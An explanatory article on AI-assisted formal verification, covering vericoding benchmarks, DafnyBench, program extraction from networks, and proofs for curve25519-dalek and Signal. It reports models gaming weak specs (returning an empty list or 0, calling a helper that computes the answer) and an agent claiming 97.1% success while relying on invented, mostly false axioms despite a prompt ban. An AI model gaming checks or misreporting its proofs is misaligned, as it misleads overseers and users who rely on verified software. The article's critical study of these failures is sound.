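Some solutions passed by exploiting weak specs. The team inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specs were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. One Lean task asked for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its human-written spec required that an item appear in the output if and only if it appeared in the input and occurred exactly once in the output. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list. An empty list contains no items, so both sides of the condition are false for every item, and the proof passed.

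Most tasks require a single function, and solutions are typically shorter than 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often. The scores are therefore weak evidence about large programs, in which many functions have to work together and somebody has to decide what each one should guarantee.

### Proving existing Dafny code

A separate experiment used DafnyBench, which Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and others released in 2024. Each of its 782 tasks gives the model a finished Dafny program and its spec without the hints the prover needs, such as the loop statement in the addition example. The model only has to restore the hints. Claude 3 Opus set the first record in June 2024, with a score of 68%.

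The reported rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year compares that single model with the combined successes of several newer ones. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, still a large improvement that cut the failure rate from 32% to 11%. However, many of the programs in DafnyBench came from public GitHub pages, so newer models may have seen the missing hints in training.

In June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues reported in *AxDafny* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.7% on DafnyBench when given up to 20 attempts with feedback from the verifier, and 68.5% with a single attempt. Much of the progress on this test therefore comes from letting a model correct its mistakes. DafnyBench can now measure little further improvement.

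### Harder tests in 2026

Breen and colleagues also built a harder test from 250 programming-competition problems, in which the model has to write both the code and the proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt. With repeated attempts, their system solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

They then ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the original competition tests. Only 38 of the 127 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the cause was the slow conversion from Dafny to Python. The specs also set no limit on running time, so the system could use slow methods that were easier to prove correct.

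Max Tan, a co-author of the vericoding benchmark, tried two ways to improve on its results in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised. He first used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely, with success determined by the verifier. A small model's average score on unseen Dafny tasks rose from 2% to 58%, but the model had largely learned to exploit bad specs. The spec for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another spec contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

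Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks for specs that matched the description, revealed little of the solution and were not too easy. This left 1,149 tasks, so the 82% headline result for Dafny includes many that are easier than they look or less faithful to their descriptions. After training on the filtered tasks, the model scored 9.7%. A later run reached 31.1%, but it used a larger model and allowed four attempts with error messages, so the gain has no single cause. In the logged test runs, 87 of 90 successes came at the first attempt, which suggests that the model had become better at writing first drafts but had hardly learned to repair them.

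The other method, recursive inference, leaves the model unchanged but structures its search for a proof. The model sketches a proof as a series of smaller claims, tries to prove each one, and splits any that are still too hard. Lean then checks the reassembled proof. For a program that joins two arrays, the claims covered the length of the result, the positions of the first array's items, and the positions of the second array's items. On 26 Lean tasks that an earlier attempt had failed to solve, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved 12 with ordinary retries and 18 with the full method. The cost per solved task rose from $1.57 to $7.37.

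Newer models may improve results more than either method. With ordinary retries, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 62.6% of the Lean tasks Tan took from Verina. In the 2025 benchmark, no single model solved more than 15.3% of the Verina tasks, though the set-ups differed somewhat.

AI now produces machine-checked proofs much harder than any in these tests. Tan notes that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and used Lean to prove long-standing open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 27% success rate for Lean in the 2025 benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how hard a theorem AI can prove. But mathematicians had already posed those problems, just as people supply the specs for vericoding.

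### From trained networks to readable programs

Vericoding starts from a spec, but the 2023 plan also needs a way to get useful abilities out of neural networks. Tegmark's group tested this. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained small networks on 62 simple tasks and tried to convert each network into a Python program automatically. The method succeeded on 32 tasks (52%), including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30.

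The networks read a list one item at a time and keep a few internal numbers as memory. The method searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, simplifies it, and looks for a pattern in the memory values. For example, if the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the network is storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 in a scaled and shifted form. The method then tabulates how the memory changes with each input and searches for the shortest formula that fits the table.

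Tegmark and Liu used binary addition for their demonstration. The memory values fell into four clusters, which correspond to two bits, one for the current output digit and one for the carry. The extracted program was the schoolbook method. They describe their Dafny proof as covering any binary numbers, but the Dafny code, which they converted by hand, fixes the length at ten digits. That leaves about a million possible pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all.

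The method failed when a network's memory was too noisy or stored continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7. The 52% overstates how often the whole process works, because Michaud and colleagues excluded every task their networks failed to learn perfectly.

Later work turned to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered short, readable programs from small transformers trained on formal problems, and *Weights to Code* (2026) extracted programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". These networks are still far from the large systems covered by Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can export more of their knowledge.

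By November 2026, language models could do some of this by reading a network's weights, its internal numbers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given the weights as text and cannot run the network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), several models translated a small network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. GPT-5.6 Sol's program matched the network in every game state, and two other models found that the network ignores the bricks. But OpenAI's Astra had written this network's weights directly instead of training it, using only 4% of them, many with very large values that act as on-off switches. A network trained on the same game used nearly all its weights, most of them tiny, and would probably be much harder to translate.

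## Verifying software in use: an encryption library and Signal

Most benchmark tasks require one short function that nobody will rely on, but BAIF has also tried its methods on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used by thousands of projects, including Signal and the anonymity network Tor. The library's arithmetic lets two phones agree on a secret key over a connection that anyone can intercept, and lets a device sign what it sends.

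Faults in such code are easy to miss. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, names missed carries as a typical bug in cryptographic libraries. Tests will hardly ever catch a missed carry that occurs for only one input in a billion.

### A number in five parts

Tegmark and his colleagues used a carrying function from this library as their example in Paris. The library calculates modulo *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that only the remainder after division by *p* matters. Such a number needs 255 bits, but the processor handles 64 at a time. The code therefore stores it in five 64-bit parts, which stand for

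*N* = *a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄.

Each part needs only 51 of its 64 bits, so the code can add several numbers before it has to carry. When it does carry, it splits each part into its low 51 bits *rᵢ* and an overflow *cᵢ*, so that *aᵢ* = *rᵢ* + 2⁵¹*cᵢ*, and moves each overflow up to the next part. The top overflow has no next part. It stands for *c*₄ × 2²⁵⁵, and since 2²⁵⁵ = *p* + 19, the code adds 19*c*₄ to the lowest part instead. The new parts are

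*r*₀ + 19*c*₄, *r*₁ + *c*₀, *r*₂ + *c*₁, *r*₃ + *c*₂, *r*₄ + *c*₃.

The theorem has no preconditions, so it covers every possible input of five 64-bit parts. Its postconditions are that the output equals the input modulo *p*, and that each output part and the output as a whole are bounded.

Only the last carry changes the number. It replaces *c*₄ × 2²⁵⁵ with 19*c*₄, so the input exceeds the output by *c*₄(2²⁵⁵ − 19) = *c*₄*p*. Each 13-bit overflow is at most 8,191, so every output part stays below 2⁵². The whole output is less than 2*p*, so subtracting *p* at most once gives the exact remainder. For example, if the input is 2²⁵⁵, the function returns 19. A faulty version that dropped *c*₄ would still pass every test in which the top part did not overflow.

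### Two routes to a proof

BAIF has pursued two kinds of proof for this library. In the first, people write Verus specs and proofs in the same files as the Rust code. Partway through the work, BAIF's project page, *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, listed 607 functions, 84 with specs and 43 with finished proofs. BAIF has since completed the Verus proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at five months of focused effort by three people.

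The second route uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that Aeneas relies on Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may change which data. Those rules let Aeneas turn each Rust function into a mathematical function whose result is a value, a crash or a failure to finish. People or AI agents then prove theorems about the Lean version. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company applies the same method to its own cryptographic library.

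Aeneas does not translate "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer switches off some of the compiler's checks, and parts of Signal contain such code. BAIF's Lean project covers only a chosen subset of the library's version for ordinary 64-bit processors. According to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*, the team sometimes alters the Rust source so that Aeneas can translate it, and records the changes in a public file.

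Sun and colleagues also tested how much of the Verus work an AI could repeat. They kept the specs of the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms, and removed everything in between. Claude Fable 5, working inside their system CryptoProver, wrote new internal specs and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. This isn't directly comparable with the original five months, which is calendar time rather than hours worked. The AI also started with the public specs, and people had chosen the order of its proofs.

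In an earlier run, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. One was that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the ban. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. CryptoProver now rejects new axioms automatically.

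### VeriLib and the trusted base

A proof can therefore pass its checker and still depend on something false. Verus's equivalent of Lean's "sorry" is "admit". Both are useful placeholders during a long project, and BAIF's Lean build allows them, but a reader may see a proved function and not notice that it calls others that nobody has proved.

BAIF's toolkit VeriLib addresses this with small programs called probes. One probe maps which Rust functions call which. Others collect the specs and proof results from Verus, look for "sorry" in Lean, and match each Rust function to its Lean translation. VeriLib merges the results into one map, which shows every "sorry", "admit" and axiom with a reason for each.

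The Verus proof relies on 48 axioms. In a change to the project's documentation, the contributor astefano sorted their justifications into six types, including published standards, research papers, cryptographic assumptions and "tested". The last presumably means that the axiom has passed tests but has no proof, so a reviewer can start with those. VeriLib cannot check whether an axiom is true or a spec is right, but 48 statements are few enough for an expert to read.

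### Signal Shot

On 20 April 2026, BAIF and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot at Software Verification in Lean (SViL 2026), a workshop and hackathon they organised in Paris. Bhargavan's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes Signal Shot as a challenge to the community to verify both the Signal protocol and app. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested encrypted messaging as one of the first targets.

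Three weeks earlier, at a pre-launch meeting, de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, had argued that AI was already capable enough and that the tools were now the obstacle. His evidence was zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose AI had rewritten it in Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original data, for inputs under a gigabyte. (A program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the spec does not guarantee that the files get smaller.)

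The plan starts with two jobs in parallel. One is to prove that the designs of Signal's protocols are secure against an explicit model of the attacker. These protocols include PQXDH, the handshake that opens a conversation; the Double Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth; and SPQR, which adds protection against future quantum computers. The other job is to translate individual functions from Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and prove that each does what its spec requires. As usual at BAIF, humans write the specs.

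The next stage connects the two kinds of proof by showing that the code meets the assumptions of the protocol proof. Suppose a protocol is proved secure as long as every message gets a new number, and the code takes the numbers from a 32-bit counter. The function proof shows that the counter goes up by one and returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. Both proofs are valid, but the app reuses a number after about 4.3 billion messages. The final stage covers session management (how the app opens, stores and replaces conversations) and the security of the protocols when they run together.

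BAIF is paying for at least some of this work. Runtime Verification, a company that plans to take part, says Signal Shot is funding the proof but doesn't give an amount. Cryspen, where Bhargavan works, plans to contribute tools and expertise together with the developers of Aeneas. At the launch, much of the map of Signal's code was still empty, and BAIF used its slides to ask the audience to help fill in specifications and proofs. There is no public record of Signal Shot completing a stage by early December 2026.

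### DeepMind's proof

Google completed a large part of this work first. On 10 November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs that connect the security of Signal's protocol to the unmodified code of libsignal, its reference implementation. All nine authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. Some of the people involved have links to Signal Shot. Sam Schlesinger is on BAIF's list of collaborators, and Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli sit with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science (Lean FRO, 2026).

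The proofs cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet, which combines the Double Ratchet with SPQR. In the proofs, the attacker can control the network and Signal's servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything stored on one party's device. Even then, earlier messages stay secret. Later ones become secret again after the next key update, unless the attacker actively interferes with that update.

Five people finished the proof work in four weeks, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). AI agents wrote all of the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof. Readers have to trust about 26,000 lines, of which 18,000 are specifications and definitions and 8,000 describe how the processor's instructions behave. As a test, the team put two long-fixed vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. It found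 no new flaws in the parts it covered.

Nobody needs to read the six million lines, because Lean checks them. A reader of *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) had asked who would. People do need to read the 26,000 trusted lines, and human experts reviewed every security spec.

DeepMind's proofs apply to the compiled program, so they do without both Aeneas and the Rust compiler:

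| Proof | What it relies on, besides its specs and the hardware |
|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek in Verus | Verus, the Z3 solver, the Rust compiler, 48 axioms |
| curve25519-dalek in Lean | Lean's kernel, Aeneas, specs for outside code, the Rust compiler |
| libsignal, by DeepMind | Lean's kernel, the description of the processor, specs for the basic cryptographic functions |

(BAIF's own list for the Lean route leaves out the compiler. But those proofs concern source code, and a phone runs what the compiler makes of it.)

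The proof still covers much less than Signal as people use it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team checked a small program built around libsignal's one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. The proof leaves out group chats, key generation and sealed sender, the feature that hides who sent a message, and the machine-code theorems assume that each person uses one device. The team proved that adding SPQR leaves the system no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, but not that it provides the extra recovery from quantum attacks for which Signal added it.

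In November 2025 Tegmark described Signal as the "first ever formally verified messaging app". This was premature, because a month earlier Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* had reported proofs for only the core of SPQR, with the full codebase "still some distance away". A year after Tegmark's claim, the goal looks much closer than most people would have guessed, but the proofs still cover only parts of a library inside the app, and neither the Android nor the iOS app has itself been formally verified.

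### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

In February 2026, Cryspen and the security firm Symbolic Software disagreed publicly over what "verified" means in practice. Cryspen promotes its cryptographic libraries as verified, and Signal depends on some of their code. On 5 February, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reported five new vulnerabilities in the libraries. A week later, Bhargavan replied for Cryspen that proofs cover only the verified modules, and that no bugs had so far been found in those. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, then listed three bugs in verified modules.

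By June, Kobeissi had counted 13 flaws in *Verification Theatre* (2026), nine of them in unverified code. Kobeissi belongs to Symbolic Software, so the count comes from one side of the dispute. One of the nine, a byte-order error on certain machines, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Another was a 32-bit message counter that silently returned to zero, which could let an attacker forge or read messages.

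Bhargavan's defence on this point is strong. HACL*, an older library Bhargavan helped build, has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, about 1% of the total. Over nine years, users found bugs more often in the connecting code than anywhere else. Bhargavan volunteered that the team had also twice found mistakes in the specs. That record suggests that verification removes bugs where people apply it, and that reviewers should concentrate on the rest.

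The three flaws in code that Cryspen listed as verified are more awkward. One concerned ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard that shrinks numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand a number *x*, the program computes 3,329*x*/2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can do this by adding half the divisor, 2*ᵈ*⁻¹, before dividing, then dropping the fraction. The spec instead added 1,664, which is the right constant for shrinking. With *d* = 4, zero should expand to zero, but the spec gave 1,664/16 = 104. A second spec left out a conversion step. The third flaw was a lemma stating that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit.

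In both cases where the specification was wrong, the Rust code was correct, so users got the right results. Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the mistakes, because correct code cannot match a wrong formula. An attempt to prove the false lemma would also have failed. Symbolic Software found that Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant modules by default without checking their proofs, while the documentation marked them as verified. These errors are therefore good evidence that a "verified" label means little unless readers can see which proofs a machine has checked, but they are weak evidence against proof checking itself. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen runs verification on every change, but he also said that some of the code did not have proofs yet and that Cryspen had begun to clarify its documentation.

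The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected fixes that it later adopted, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient.

For Signal Shot, the practical lesson is to keep records of what has been checked. BAIF stores a fingerprint of each Verus verification run on the Ethereum blockchain, with the code version and the number of functions proved, which would make it easier to spot code labelled as verified that had not been fully checked. These records would not help if the tool that translates the code for verification were faulty. Symbolic Software later criticised one such tool, Cryspen's Rust translator Hax, in *The Verification Facade* (2026). Signal Shot mainly plans to use Aeneas, which carries the same kind of risk, because if the translation is wrong, Lean will correctly check a theorem about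 a different program. BAIF describes proofs of Aeneas's own soundness as ongoing.

### Outside a finished Signal proof

Even if Signal Shot completes every stage, its proofs will assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as recovering a secret key from a public one on Curve25519. BAIF's proofs also leave out hardware faults and side channels, in which an attacker infers a key from a device's timing or power use.

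Secure encryption also does not establish who is at the other end. DeepMind's proofs assume that both people already hold each other's genuine keys. If someone compromised Signal's servers and substituted a key at first contact, the app could correctly encrypt messages for the wrong person. Signal's *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* describes a separate defence, in which users' apps and outside auditors check that everyone sees the same key for a given phone number or username.

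Signal has to decrypt a message on the phone to display it, and at that point the operating system can read it, as can any spyware that controls the system. A bug in the interface that showed the wrong contact's name above a chat would lead people to send secrets to the wrong person, even if every cryptographic theorem held. The same would happen if a user added the wrong person to a group. A commenter on Schneier's post recommended encrypting messages on a separate device from the one that sends them, but conceded that hardly anyone would put up with the inconvenience.
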